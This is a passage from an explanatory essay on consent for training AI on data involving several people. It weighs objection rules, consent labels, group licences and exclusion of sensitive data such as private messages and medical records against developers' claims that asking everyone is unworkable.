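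The duty would be much easier to fulfill for meeting recorders and messaging apps, which are already connected to everyone involved. It seems reasonable for these services.

Removing a record when one party objects would keep far more data. In the example above, a developer that removed every picture showing an objector would lose 23 per cent of the pictures. The rule would also exclude data from people who wanted to share, since Dan's objection removes Ana's picture too. The developer must check that the objector is in the picture, which may mean collecting more information about him. And the rule protects only people who know about the picture in time to object. A public search tool and a waiting period before training would help, but a tool that found people by their faces would create a new privacy problem.

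Labels attached to each record could show later users how many people it concerns and which of them agreed. Lee and colleagues call for a standard way to signal consent to training, with opt-in as the default. But labels are easy to lose or leave blank. Only 2.3 per cent of the images Lee and colleagues examined had anything in the copyright field of their metadata. A label with names would also publish a list of who was at the party, so it would be safer to record the number of people and a code. The uploader would probably fill in the label, and an uploader like Ana has little reason to mention that Dan has not agreed.

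Group licences would spread the cost of negotiating. In the Nordic countries, a society that represents many authors in a field can license works by authors who never joined, though those authors can opt out. This works well for published books and music, where most owners mainly want payment and credit. It is a poor fit for private messages, because a society of chat users would have no more authority over a non-member's words than a cooperative would.

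The last option is to leave out the kinds of data that could do the most harm, such as private messages, medical records, genomes and pictures of children, unless every identifiable party has agreed. People would then not have to discover a use of their data and object to it. This would disadvantage some people who want to be represented, such as patients with rare diseases or speakers of small languages, so the exception for full agreement matters. Filters also make mistakes, and one that caught 99 per cent of ten million children's pictures would still let 100,000 through.

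### Is asking everyone unworkable?

Developers have a strong case against a general duty to ask for consent. CommonPool has 12.8 billion images. At the Bartz cost of $30 a person, contacting one person per image would cost $384 billion, far more than the images could be worth. Many of these people cannot be identified, and some are dead. Requiring full consent would also skew the data towards people who reply to requests and groups that agree. Large companies could buy licences or use their own customers' data, while universities and small developers would have little left. Longpre and colleagues warn that restrictions on collecting data from websites already affect non-commercial research.

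These arguments are convincing against a requirement to ask everyone about every image on the web, but they do much less to justify training on private messages or medical records. If asking is impossible, the developer can leave the record out, and leaving out one chat barely affects the model. A developer who argues that a single chat matters too little to require consent cannot easily argue that the model needs it.

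Leaving out all shared data would remove most conversations and family photographs from training, so developers can reply that small losses add up. But none of the milder options requires leaving it all out. A developer could keep public pictures unless someone in them objects, and use private conversations only from services that had asked all the participants for permission.

Asking also becomes more practical when somebody has a reason to pay for it. Once Anthropic faced a trial, the lawyers and administrator found contact details for at least one likely owner of each book in more than 99 per cent of cases on the list. But only about one in eight of the roughly four million different works Anthropic had downloaded met the conditions for inclusion, which required registration with the US Copyright Office. The rest were mostly unregistered, and many were in languages other than English.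 A duty to ask that depended on existing registers would leave out the owners of these works again.
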